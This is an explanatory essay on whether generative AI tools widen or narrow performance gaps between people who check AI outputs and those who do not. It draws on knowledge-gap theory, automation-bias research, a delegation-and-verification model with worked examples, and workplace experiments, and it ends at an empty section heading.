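# Do AI tools widen the gap between people who check their outputs and people who do not?

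## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Generative AI tools are programs that produce text, computer code, images or advice in response to requests in ordinary language. Text tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from very large collections of writing. An answer takes seconds and costs almost nothing. Some answers are wrong, though they usually read as smoothly as correct ones, and researchers call these wrong answers hallucinations. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used these tools, about two thirds said they had come across a hallucination.

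The claim is that people who check AI outputs will gain an advantage over people who do not, in the quality of their work, their influence over decisions and their ability to persuade others. Checking, or verification, means taking any step to find out whether an output is right before acting on it, such as redoing a calculation, looking up a source or running a test. Passive use means acting on an output without any such step.

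In March 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* made a related claim, describing "AI fluency" as a new form of economic inequality. The column drew on data from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. People who had used Claude for six months or more had a 10 per cent higher success rate in their conversations with it. Length of use is a poor measure of checking, though, because someone can use a chatbot every day for a year and never check its answers. Anthropic's researchers also acknowledged that more sophisticated users may have signed up first.

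### The knowledge gap hypothesis

The idea that more information can widen inequality is much older than chatbots. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed that when the mass media put more information into a society, people of higher socioeconomic status take it up faster than people of lower status, so the knowledge gap between them grows. They used education as their indicator of status, and thought that less educated people also learn, but more slowly. They argued that educated people learn faster because they read better, already know more about the topic, know more people who discuss it and seek out such news more often, and because newspapers are written with them in mind.

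Tichenor and colleagues' best-known evidence comes from national opinion polls. The share of college-educated Americans who believed that people would reach the moon rose from under 20 per cent in 1949 to over 80 per cent in 1965. Among those with a grade-school education, it was only 38 per cent in 1965. A newspaper strike in 1959 allowed a rough test of whether the knowledge gap is smaller when people get less news. After a week without local papers, college-educated residents of one community outscored those with a high-school education by 0.44 items on an eleven-item test of current events. In a nearby community that still had its newspaper, the difference was 1.08 items. Tichenor and colleagues called their interpretation tentative because the two communities differed in industry and wealth, and nobody had tested the residents before the strike.

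They also ran a field experiment with 600 people in Minneapolis and St. Paul, who each read two science articles and then said what they recalled. Education correlated more strongly with understanding when the press had already covered the topic heavily. When the second article was about social science, for example, the correlation was 0.28 for heavily covered topics and 0.12 for the others. For the first article read, the differences were too small to rule out chance.

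The hypothesis has held up fairly well. In *What we do and don't know*, Lind and Boomgaarden (2019) pooled studies published between 1966 and 2018 and found support for the hypothesis's central assumption. Online media were among the channels that appeared to widen gaps, while television appeared only to maintain them. Tichenor and colleagues did not think widening was inevitable. They thought a gap could close if coverage stayed heavy long enough for slower groups to catch up, as they believed had happened with the moon landing of 1969, but they argued that the media usually lose interest before then.

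Morisco (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective*, applies the idea to AI. Earlier research examined who acquires information, and later work on the "digital divide" examined who has access to digital technology and how they use it. AI tools are now widely available, and much of their output has no identifiable source. Morisco therefore argues that the new inequality lies in how people evaluate that output, and predicts that better-educated people will tend to question it and put it in context, while less-educated people will tend to rely on it directly. The paper has no data to support this, and Morisco acknowledges that education is a simplification, since prior knowledge and digital skills may also matter.

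A chatbot can explain a subject at whatever level the user asks for, which should weaken some of the disadvantages on the 1970 list, such as difficulty with newspaper prose. It does less for readers who lack the prior knowledge to notice a wrong answer. Whether AI widens or narrows the old gap depends on which of these effects is larger, and we can't tell that from the hypothesis alone.

### The chain of causes

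The claim is easier to test as a chain of five links, each of which could turn out to be false.

1. AI makes answers cheap, so judging them becomes the scarce step. This fails in any field where AI is so reliable that checking adds almost nothing, or where checking is as cheap as producing.
2. People differ in how well they judge AI output. This fails if the differences vanish once people face the same task with the same time and the same stakes.
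3. People who judge better get better results. This fails if checkers and passive users with the same tool and the same deadline hand in equally good work, perhaps because checking uses up the time that the tool saved.
4. Better results bring influence. This fails if colleagues, managers and audiences give no more weight to people whose work is more accurate.
5. The difference grows over time. This fails if studies that follow the same people find it steady or shrinking.

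The claim holds only if all five links hold, and a study that confirms one does not establish the next. Some of the links also use ambiguous terms. "Judging well" could refer to how often a person checks or to how much the checking achieves. The second can be measured as verification reliability, which is how likely a person is to detect an AI error for a given amount of checking effort. Under some assumptions, a small difference in verification reliability produces a large difference in results. The amount of effort may depend partly on temperament, which psychologists try to measure with a questionnaire on need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking.

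Donohue, Tichenor and Olien (1973) argued in *Mass Media Functions, Knowledge and Social Control* that control of knowledge is central to gaining and keeping power, but they were writing about the mass media as part of a whole social system. An employee who knows that a figure is wrong gains influence from that knowledge only if somebody listens.

The usual argument that the gap grows over time is that checking keeps a person's judgement in practice, and people who accept answers without checking may lose that judgement. Decades ago, researchers who studied industrial automation saw the same danger in operators who mostly watched a machine and had to take over in the rare emergencies when it failed.

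### Four gaps

People arguing about AI and inequality often conflate four things. A gap in output quality is a difference in how good two people's work is. A gap in accuracy of belief is a difference in how much of what they believe is true. Decision-making power concerns whose judgement settles a matter, and persuasive power concerns who can change other people's minds.

Gaps in output quality, understanding and influence can move in opposite directions. Suppose two analysts at a bank use the same chatbot to draft a report on a company, and the reports come out equally good, so no gap in output quality remains. One analyst has traced the figures to the company's accounts and knows that the growth forecast rests on a guess. The other takes the forecast as fact, and may now be further from the truth than if the report had required a week of reading. If the analyst who didn't check is the senior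 one, that analyst's view still decides what the bank does. A client may also find the unhedged report more convincing, in which case checking has made the other analyst less persuasive.

### Skill-biased and skill-compressing technology

A technology is skill-biased when it raises the output of stronger performers more than that of weaker ones, and skill-compressing when it does the reverse. An invented example shows how checking matters here. Asha and Ben answer the same 100 questions. Without AI, Asha gets 75 right and Ben gets 45.

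| Situation | Asha | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| AI is right on 80 questions; both accept every answer | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| AI is right on 80 questions; Ben accepts every answer, Asha finds and corrects half of the errors | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| AI is right on 50 questions; Ben accepts every answer, Asha uses it only to correct 10 of her own mistakes | 85 | 50 | 35 |

The weaker AI is skill-biased here because Asha gains 10 correct answers from it and Ben gains only 5. The better AI is skill-compressing even when Asha checks and Ben does not, because she gains 15 and he gains 35. Two observers could describe this second case in opposite ways. One compares a checker with a passive user and sees Asha ahead by 10 because she checks. The other compares the workplace before and after AI and sees her lead fall from 30 to 10. Both are right, and a good deal of disagreement about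 AI and inequality comes from people not saying which comparison they mean.

How much the gap narrows also depends on how it is measured. Without AI, Ben makes 55 errors to Asha's 25, or 2.2 times as many. When both use the better AI and Asha checks its output, he makes 20 to her 10. The difference falls from 30 errors to 10, but a client comparing their error rates would still find Ben twice as error-prone.

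### Automation complacency and automation bias

Research on how people supervise fallible machines began long before generative AI, in fields such as aviation and process control, where people monitored computers that did much of the routine work. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system because it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on the system's output instead of looking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it.

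Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA on work with the researcher Kathleen Mosier. In one experiment, 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever one of 100 events occurred. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events, but it missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

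Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each error by glancing at an accurate instrument. The aid caused errors that rarely occurred without it, but it improved performance overall, with about 89 correct responses to the 100 events, compared with 84 in the unaided group. Students with the aid underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. People can evidently doubt a machine in general and still fail to check it in a particular case.

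A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Telling participants that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen or adding a second crew member. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six under the ordinary training to 2.59, but did not reduce omission errors.

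Divided attention is part of the explanation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental literature and concluded that complacency arises when people are doing several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. This fits Skitka's students, who also had to operate a joystick. The finding also suggests that a busy person may check less than an equally able person who is not busy.

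Many writers use the term over-reliance for following an AI output when it is wrong and when one's own judgement or a check would have done better. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) objected that the word can misdescribe why people miss errors. It suggests that people trust the tool too much and that training would fix the problem, when several other mechanisms may be at work. The term is safest as a description of what happened that doesn't imply a cause. A related measure, the override rate, is the share of cases in which a user who has seen the AI's answer rejects it. A high override rate is not good in itself, because a user who rejects everything also rejects the correct answers.

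Checking was easier in the cockpit experiments than it is with a chatbot. The students had perfectly accurate gauges in front of them and only had to look at them. A person who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction has to check the answer by finding a reliable source, reading it and understanding it.

People can rely on a tool and still think for themselves. In cognitive offloading, a person hands a limited subtask to a tool but keeps control of the reasoning. For example, an engineer might let software solve the equations and then ask whether the resulting beam is plausible. The researchers Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. The two can look alike to an observer because the person copies down a result in both cases.

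### Checking as a scale of behaviour

The same person checks some AI answers and accepts others unchecked, often within an hour. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 AI users in the United States for *When Should I Trust This?* and found that most check answers at least some of the time, depending on the context. In their separate experiment with 5,151 participants, people were sceptical of answers to medical questions whatever signs of confidence or sources accompanied them. One respondent to Ryser and colleagues trusted an answer completely where a mistake would not matter, but only 70 or 80 per cent where it had to be correct. "Verifier" and "passive consumer" are therefore best understood as two ends of a scale, and a person's position on it changes with the task, the stakes and the time available.

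People still differ in where they tend to fall on that scale. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) introduced a questionnaire on critical thinking in AI use. In a fact-checking task, people with higher scores checked AI statements more often, used a wider range of methods and judged more accurately which statements were true. This correlation makes the second link in the chain plausible, but it does not show that the checking caused the better judgements.

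People can check AI outputs often without checking them well. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), a study of university students, participants strongly endorsed verification but reported less growth in their ability to evaluate whether an output was accurate. One student counted agreement between AI responses as a check, which gives little protection if the tools share a mistake. Another at first accepted a wrong answer about tax law, an unfamiliar subject, and concluded that judging AI output depends on understanding the field. That student's verification reliability might be high in one course and close to zero in another.

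## How small differences in checking skill can produce large differences in results

People who do the same job can differ a good deal in how reliably they spot wrong AI answers. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models mathematically what happens when such people get the same tool. In the model, a gap can open between two workers who were equally good before they had the tool, and it can close again. The main example uses invented numbers, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the gap in any real workplace.

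In the model, a worker faces a single task, which either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses d, the probability of delegating the task to the AI instead of doing it by hand, and s, the effort to spend on checking the AI's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. A worker who finds an error discards the AI's answer and redoes the task. The probability of success is

p(d,s) = (1 − d)p_w + d p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

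where:

- p_w is the probability that the worker succeeds when doing the task by hand.
- p_a is the probability that the AI's answer is right.
- φ(s) (phi) is the probability that a worker who spends effort s on checking notices a wrong answer. It is zero without effort, and each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before.

The three terms in the sum are the three ways to succeed: the worker does the task correctly by hand, the AI gets it right, or the AI gets it wrong and the worker notices and redoes it correctly.

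Huang and colleagues write verification reliability as α. In their main example, a worker who checks with effort s notices a share φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of the AI's errors. At an effort of 0.5, a worker with a reliability of 1.0 notices half of the errors, and a worker with a reliability of 0.1 notices about 9 per cent.

Effort also reduces the worker's payoff. Doing the task by hand subtracts 5(1 − β) points, where β (beta) is execution efficiency, so a more efficient worker loses fewer points. Checking subtracts s points, and redoing a failed task subtracts as many as doing it by hand from the start. The AI's work subtracts nothing. Success adds 8 points and failure subtracts 6, so 14 points depend on the result. The worker chooses the d and s that give the highest expected payoff after subtracting the points for effort.

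### Why the best choice jumps

For any given amount of checking, each extra percentage point of delegation changes the worker's payoff by the same amount. The worker therefore does best by always delegating if that amount is positive and by never delegating if it is negative. A tiny change in ability can move the worker from never delegating to always delegating if it turns a slight loss from delegating into a slight gain.

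Huang and colleagues prove that workers fall into three groups. Workers with high reliability delegate and check. Among those with low reliability, less efficient workers delegate without checking because doing the task by hand takes them so much effort, while more efficient workers keep doing it by hand. In the main example, an efficiency of 0.72 separates these last two groups.

The boundary between unchecked and checked delegation is less abrupt in that example, because the best checking effort starts at zero and grows as reliability increases. Huang and colleagues found that effort can still jump if the first bit of checking is disproportionately hard or achieves almost nothing. That seems realistic for many tasks. For example, checking a citation requires finding the document before reading it.

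### Two equally good workers

Leo and Hana are two invented workers with the default numbers from the paper. Each succeeds 75 per cent of the time by hand and has an efficiency of 0.6, which gives each a task cost of 5 × 0.4 = 2. The AI is right 65 per cent of the time. Leo's verification reliability is 0.1 and Hana's is 1.0.

Both gain from delegating even if they never check. They save 2 in effort and lose 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 from the AI's lower accuracy, which leaves them 0.6 better off.

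Catching an error gives a 75 per cent chance of turning a failure into a success but requires redoing the task, so it is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2 = 8.5. The AI is wrong 35 per cent of the time, so the expected value of perfect detection is 0.35 × 8.5 = 2.975. Each worker therefore chooses checking effort s to maximise 2.975φ(s) − s. At the margin, an extra unit of effort adds 2.975 × 2α/(1 + 2αs)² to this total and subtracts 1.

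For Leo, that return starts at 2.975 × 0.2 = 0.595 and then falls. Checking is never worthwhile for him, so he accepts the AI's answers, and his success rate drops from 75 to 65 per cent.

For Hana, the return starts at 2.975 × 2 = 5.95. She keeps checking until it has fallen to 1:

5.95/(1 + 2s)² = 1, so 1 + 2s ≈ 2.44 and s ≈ 0.72

At that level of effort, she catches about 59 per cent of the AI's errors (1 − 1/2.44). Her success rate is about 80.5 per cent (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.59 × 0.75).

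Hana and Leo were level before, but they are now 15.5 points apart. About two thirds of that gap comes from Leo doing worse, and the rest from Hana doing better. Even if Leo were made to check at the maximum effort of 1, he would catch one error in six and succeed about 69 per cent of the time, which is still worse than working by hand.

At this efficiency, a worker starts to check once their reliability passes about 0.17, but regains the old success rate of 75 per cent only at about 0.44. Workers between those two levels check the AI's output and still do worse than they did without it. A worker with a reliability of 0.5 chooses almost exactly the same effort as Hana and succeeds 76 per cent of the time, so Hana's lead over that worker comes almost entirely from how effective her checking is.

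Hana is ten times as reliable as Leo, which is a large difference. Very small differences matter only near the boundaries, where they can work against the better checker. Take two workers with an efficiency of 0.73, one with a reliability just under 0.204 and the other just over it. The slightly worse checker works by hand and succeeds 75 per cent of the time, while the slightly better one, for whom delegation has just become worthwhile, delegates, checks lightly and succeeds about 68 per cent of the time. At an efficiency of 0.9, crossing the boundary instead raises success from 75 to about 78 per cent. Small differences in speed can have a larger effect. A poor checker with an efficiency of 0.73 works by hand and succeeds 75 per cent of the time, while an equally poor checker at 0.71 delegates and succeeds 65 per cent of the time.

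In the model, a small difference in checking skill can completely change how someone works, but a strong checker's large advantage over a weak one builds up gradually.

### What happens as the AI improves

If the AI's accuracy changes and everything else stays the same, the gap between Leo and Hana first opens and then closes.

| AI accuracy | Leo | Hana | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | by hand, 75% | by hand, 75% | 0 |
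| 60% | by hand, 75% | delegates and checks, 78.5% | 3.5 |
| 61% | delegates unchecked, 61% | delegates and checks, 78.9% | 17.9 |
| 65% | delegates unchecked, 65% | delegates and checks, 80.5% | 15.5 |
| 80% | delegates unchecked, 80% | delegates and checks, 86.9% | 6.9 |
| 95% | delegates unchecked, 95% | delegates unchecked, 95% | 0 |

A very inaccurate AI is no use to either Hana or Leo. When it is somewhat more accurate, only Hana benefits from using it, because she can catch enough of its mistakes. Just below 61 per cent accuracy, Leo is tempted to use it too, and the gap widens sharply because his results become much worse. After that, every improvement in accuracy helps him more than her, since there are fewer errors left for her to find. At 80 per cent, her optimal checking effort has fallen from 0.72 to 0.42, and above about 94 per cent she stops checking too.

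A more accurate AI can also lower an individual worker's success rate. Nora, another invented worker, has the same reliability as Leo (0.1) but a higher efficiency (0.8), so the task takes her an effort of only 1. When the AI is right 65 per cent of the time, delegating would save her that effort but lose her 1.4 in results, so she works by hand. If the AI's accuracy rises to 70 per cent, the loss shrinks to 14 × 0.05 = 0.7, which is less than the effort she saves. She now delegates without checking, and her success rate drops from 75 to 70 per cent. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they raised accuracy by five points across the whole range of abilities. The workers who lost out were efficient but poor at checking.

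Switching to AI raises Nora's own payoff from 3.5 to 3.8 but lowers her value to her employer from 7.2 to 6.2. In the model, the employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears only 30 per cent of the worker's cost of effort. Huang and colleagues call the resulting value to the employer "worker quality". In the paper's example a worker needs 6.4 to qualify, so Nora no longer does. A slow worker with an efficiency of 0.2 and a reliability of 1.0 was worth 6.3 by hand, just short of qualifying, but is worth about 8.8 with the same AI and now ranks above Nora. Huang and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen in general. For any given efficiency, there is a level of verification reliability above which AI raises a worker's value to the employer, and some workers below it lose value.

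Better AI can also lead to worse work in other models. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a tool that sometimes helps and sometimes fails. If the tool becomes more helpful when it works but fails as often as before, people put in less effort of their own, and that effort is missing when the tool fails. Average output can then drop, depending on how quickly the returns to extra input diminish.

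*Counting the Bandages* (2026) makes a milder prediction about people who know how accurate the AI is. As long as the AI makes enough errors for checking to be worthwhile, a more accurate AI leads them to check less, and the share of tasks in which an error slips through does not improve. Huang and colleagues' model gives the same result with another common detection curve, φ(s) = 1 − e^(−αs). If catching an error is worth 8.5, the worker checks until (1 − p_a) × 8.5 × α × e^(−αs) = 1. The share of tasks with an unnoticed error, (1 − p_a)e^(−αs), therefore equals 1/(8.5α) however accurate the AI is, and the worker gets the whole benefit of a more accurate AI as time saved on checking.

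In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model a tool that at first narrows the gap between people because it replaces skill at carrying out a task. As the tool improves further, inequality may rise again because differences in judgement matter more. They suggest that current evidence of AI narrowing gaps may reflect only the early stage.

The two models differ because they involve different kinds of judgement. Hana's skill is finding the AI's mistakes, which has no value if the AI makes none. Agrawal and colleagues are partly concerned with what they call opportunity judgement, the ability to see what could be improved next. A person who finds another improvement with probability γ (gamma) each time, and gains M from each, can expect a total of γM/(1 − γ). Somebody with a γ of 0.5 can expect M, and somebody with a γ of 0.8 can expect 4M. A tool that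 doubles M raises the difference between them from 3M to 6M, and even a perfectly accurate tool would not remove it. Better AI should therefore close a gap that comes from catching errors, but could keep widening one that comes from opportunity judgement.

### Why this needs no laziness, and what overconfidence adds

Leo knows exactly how accurate the AI is and how bad he is at checking it. He weighs every unit of effort against what it would achieve, and he delegates without checking because checking takes more effort than it is worth to him. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) had already proposed a similar account, in which over-reliance is "the result of a strategic choice". It argued that people weigh the benefit of engaging with a task against the effort it takes, and are less likely to over-rely when a right answer matters a lot to them.

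Overconfidence in the AI makes things worse. Suppose the AI is right 65 per cent of the time, but Nora believes the figure is 70. She delegates work she would have done by hand had she known the true figure, and succeeds 65 per cent of the time instead of 75. Overconfidence also hurts good checkers. If Hana thinks the same AI is 80 per cent accurate, she checks less and her success rate falls from 80.5 to 77 per cent. If she thinks it is 95 per cent accurate, she stops checking and does no better than Leo. Underestimating the AI can help a weak checker. If Leo believed it was right only 60 per cent of the time, he would go back to working by hand and succeed 75 per cent of the time.

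People who trust an AI tool too much may never get the evidence that they do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a population of users who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They get accurate information about the AI only when they verify, and unverified use gives them a noisier and more favorable impression. If real people learn this way, the users who check least will also be the slowest to find out that they should check more.

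Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, give overconfidence a larger role. In their model, a worker has a fixed number of hours and can use time saved on one project to start another. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a better AI never reduces the total number of successful projects, and underrating it only slows the gains. But if the worker overrates the AI by enough, a better AI can reduce that total, even to below what the worker would achieve without AI.

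That seems to contradict the case of Nora, who judged the AI correctly and still did worse. Most of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Nora's success rate fell, but her payoff rose because she saved effort. Similarly, Qi and Wang's equations imply that, while the worker still has a reason to check, a better AI lowers the chance that any one project succeeds, and the total rises only because the worker takes on more projects. A manager who counts finished work would therefore see an improvement that a client with a single faulty report would not.

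An observer can't easily tell whether someone skips checking because they trust the AI too much or because little depends on the answer. *Counting the Bandages* suggests experiments that vary the stakes or tell participants the AI's error rate. If people start checking once they know the error rate, overconfidence was probably part of the reason they hadn't checked before. If they start checking only when the stakes are higher, a calculation like Leo's is the better explanation.

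### How well the assumptions hold

The model assumes that success matters more to the employer than to the worker, once the worker's costs are discounted. This is plausible for a salaried employee, who rarely bears the full cost of a mistake. The assumption also accounts for much of the gap between Leo and Hana. If 26 points of the workers' payoff depended on the result instead of 14, matching the employer's stake, Leo would go back to working by hand and succeed 75 per cent of the time. Hana would check as hard as she could and succeed 82.5 per cent of the time. The gap would shrink from 15.5 percentage points to 7.5.

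If a worker and an employer had identical interests, AI could never reduce the worker's value to the employer, because the worker could always ignore the tool. Success rates could still fall, because a freelancer who bears all the consequences, for example, might reasonably accept a few more errors in exchange for much less work.

Employers could try to align workers' interests with their own by paying for good results, but this becomes expensive as AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which people who review output that is almost always correct need more and more pay to stay vigilant, so a firm may sensibly prefer a less reliable tool. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a more general version: if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any human effort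 grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. For Hana to check at all, the payoff that depends on the result must exceed 16 when the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, 69 at 99 per cent and 669 at 99.9 per cent. Huang and colleagues analyse another option, paying for visible checking, which avoids tying the reward to rare AI errors.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. In the formula, a worker who catches an AI error has the usual 75 per cent chance of getting the task right on the second attempt. But the tasks the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. Suppose Hana succeeds on only 40 per cent of those tasks, though still on 75 per cent overall. Catching errors then helps her less, so she checks less, and her success rate is about 70 per cent. Her lead over Leo shrinks to 5 points, and both do worse than they did by hand. Qi and Wang's model also treats human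 and AI success as independent, so it may overstate the value of human correction in the same way.

Huang and colleagues partly address this in an extension where tasks vary in difficulty and both the worker and the AI do worse on hard ones. Some workers still gained and others still lost. But workers in the extension choose the best approach for each level of difficulty, which requires them to recognise hard tasks. Someone who can't would give too much attention to easy tasks and too little to hard ones.

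In the model, workers also never reject a right answer. Real checkers do, and when Huang and colleagues fitted the model to one clinician's X-ray readings, they left out the cases in which the clinician seemed to have overruled a correct AI. Suppose a worker wrongly rejects a tenth of the AI's right answers and redoes those tasks with a 75 per cent chance of success. If the AI is right 65 per cent of the time, this lowers the worker's success rate by 0.65 × 0.1 × 0.25, or about 1.6 percentage points. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, the loss is about 2.4 points, while catching and redoing every real error would add only 3.75. False rejections can therefore cancel most of the benefit of checking when the AI is very accurate.

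The most dated feature of the paper's numerical examples is that the AI is always less accurate than the worker, although the formula allows any value. On many tasks the best current systems are more accurate than most of their users. Accepting an answer unchecked then raises the success rate, as it does for Leo when the AI reaches 80 per cent accuracy, and the model no longer predicts harm to weak checkers. Hana keeps a lead while there are still errors worth finding, but it is much smaller. The model's warning therefore applies mainly to work where the AI is less accurate than its user but still easy enough to use and accurate enough to be tempting.

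An AI that is right 95 per cent of the time across a whole job may be right only 60 per cent of the time on one part of it. A worker who relies on the overall figure will leave that part unchecked.

The model describes a single worker and a single task. When Huang and colleagues presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2026, they listed learning, loss of skill and collaboration between workers among the things still to add. The effect on inequality also depends heavily on how checking skill relates to other skills, which the model does not specify. Leo and Hana started out equally good, so any gap between them is new. If reliable checkers are usually the people who already did the best work, a moderately accurate AI extends their lead, but if some of them are slow workers with good judgement, like the one who overtook Nora, it lets them catch up.

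## Experiments in which AI narrows the gap between workers

In most experiments that give workers an AI tool, the people who do worst without it gain the most from it. A trial in Argentina found the same for people with different levels of education. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45. Of these, 520 had finished secondary school but completed less than half of any further course, and 654 had completed more than half of one.

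Every participant read a manager's email about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria, and an attached report with text, a figure and a table. They then wrote back with a diagnosis and a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model. The researchers had already given the assistant the report. Participants could earn up to about US$18, depending on how well they did.

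A language model graded the replies, giving content twice the weight of writing. Two economics students who did not know who had used AI also graded a tenth of the replies, and the correlation between their marks and the model's was above 0.9. The table gives scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, with the less educated group's average without AI set to zero.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
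|---|---|---|---|
| Task score without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Task score with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Found the cause of the problem without AI | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Found the cause of the problem with AI | 84% | 88% | 4 points |
| Follow-up score after working without AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Follow-up score after working with AI | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

AI removed three quarters of the gap in task scores between more and less educated people, and the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. If scores followed a bell curve, the average more educated person would outscore about 71 per cent of less educated people without AI, but only about 56 per cent with it. Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it.

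Participants did the follow-up straight after the task, without the assistant. They explained the cause of the problem as if their manager had asked about it, then answered two multiple-choice questions. Having used AI during the task did not harm either group's performance, and it slightly helped the less educated group. But the more educated group still led by 0.20, and the apparent drop from 0.30 could easily be due to chance. AI therefore narrowed the gap in the replies much more than the gap in what people could explain about them a few minutes later.

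About a third of eligible participants dropped out, at similar rates with and without AI. Cruces and colleagues estimate that 13 per cent of the group without the assistant used another AI tool against the rules, which would make the measured benefit of AI too small.

### Earlier results on writing, customer support and coding

Evidence that AI narrows the gap between workers dates back to the first months of ChatGPT. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 444 college-educated professionals two writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases and delicate emails. Between the tasks, half of them learned to use ChatGPT, which they could then use on the second. This group took 17 minutes on average, compared with 27 in the control group, and its grades were 0.45 standard deviations higher. The graders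 were experienced professionals who did not know who had used ChatGPT.

With ChatGPT, people saved time whether their grades on the first task were low or high. Those with low grades also improved, while those with high grades maintained them. Each extra point on the first task was associated with 0.49 extra points on the second in the control group, but only 0.25 in the ChatGPT group, so about half of the initial advantage had disappeared.

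*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents for a large software company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during chats. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30 per cent more. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant spread the best agents' habits to everyone else. The company introduced the assistant in stages and did not assign it at random, so this evidence is somewhat weaker than that from a randomised trial.

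Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, randomly assigned an AI assistant to customer service agents who handle refunds, returns and similar problems by chat. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found that customer ratings rose for lower-performing agents and fell for the top fifth, so part of the narrowing came from the best agents getting worse. Customers of these top agents also came back more often with the same problem within three days. Across all agents, the assistant raised ratings but had no significant effect on these repeat contacts, which suggests that it improved customers' experience of the service more than it improved how well their problems were solved.

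Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked well for Alibaba's top agents. Agents there handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. Their decline therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they trusted bad suggestions.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui and colleagues, combines randomised trials of an AI coding assistant among 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers completed about 26 per cent more tasks with the assistant, though the estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 per cent). Less experienced developers gained more, but they were also more likely to adopt the tool.

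*Generative AI and labour productivity*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Ant Group that found statistically significant gains mainly among junior programmers. Senior programmers accepted the same share of the AI's suggestions as juniors did, but they used the tool less. Some of the narrowing in coding may therefore come from experienced people using the tool less often, rather than from a difference in how critically the two groups treat its output.

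### Simple and complex tasks

*AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), concludes that novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, but that the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. The review classes a task as complex if it meets at least three of four conditions: it needs specialist knowledge, has an unclear goal, has parts that depend on one another, and requires a lot of context.

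Of the ten controlled trials that the review lists under simple tasks, six found that AI narrowed the gap, two found that it widened it and two did not report an effect on inequality. One of the two that found a wider gap tested Korean undergraduates on mathematics. ChatGPT lowered their average score, and the weakest students lost most because they struggled to recognise its wrong answers. AI can therefore give wrong answers even on tasks that meet the review's definition of simple.

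The gap also narrowed on a complex task in which management consultants used GPT-4 to develop and market a new product. Those with below-average initial performance improved by 43 per cent and the others by 17 per cent. But in an experiment with 1,041 working-age people in the United Kingdom, ChatGPT did not narrow differences between education groups, and inequality rose slightly on the most ambiguous of the three tasks.

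The British result need not contradict the Argentine one. Cruces and colleagues point out that education made no difference to unaided performance in the British experiment, so there was no education gap for AI to close. Their own task was hard enough for education to matter, but the attached report contained everything needed to solve it. That is a favourable setting for an AI assistant, as are most of the others, since over 70 per cent of the experiments in the review used simple, well-defined tasks.

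### How copying closes a gap

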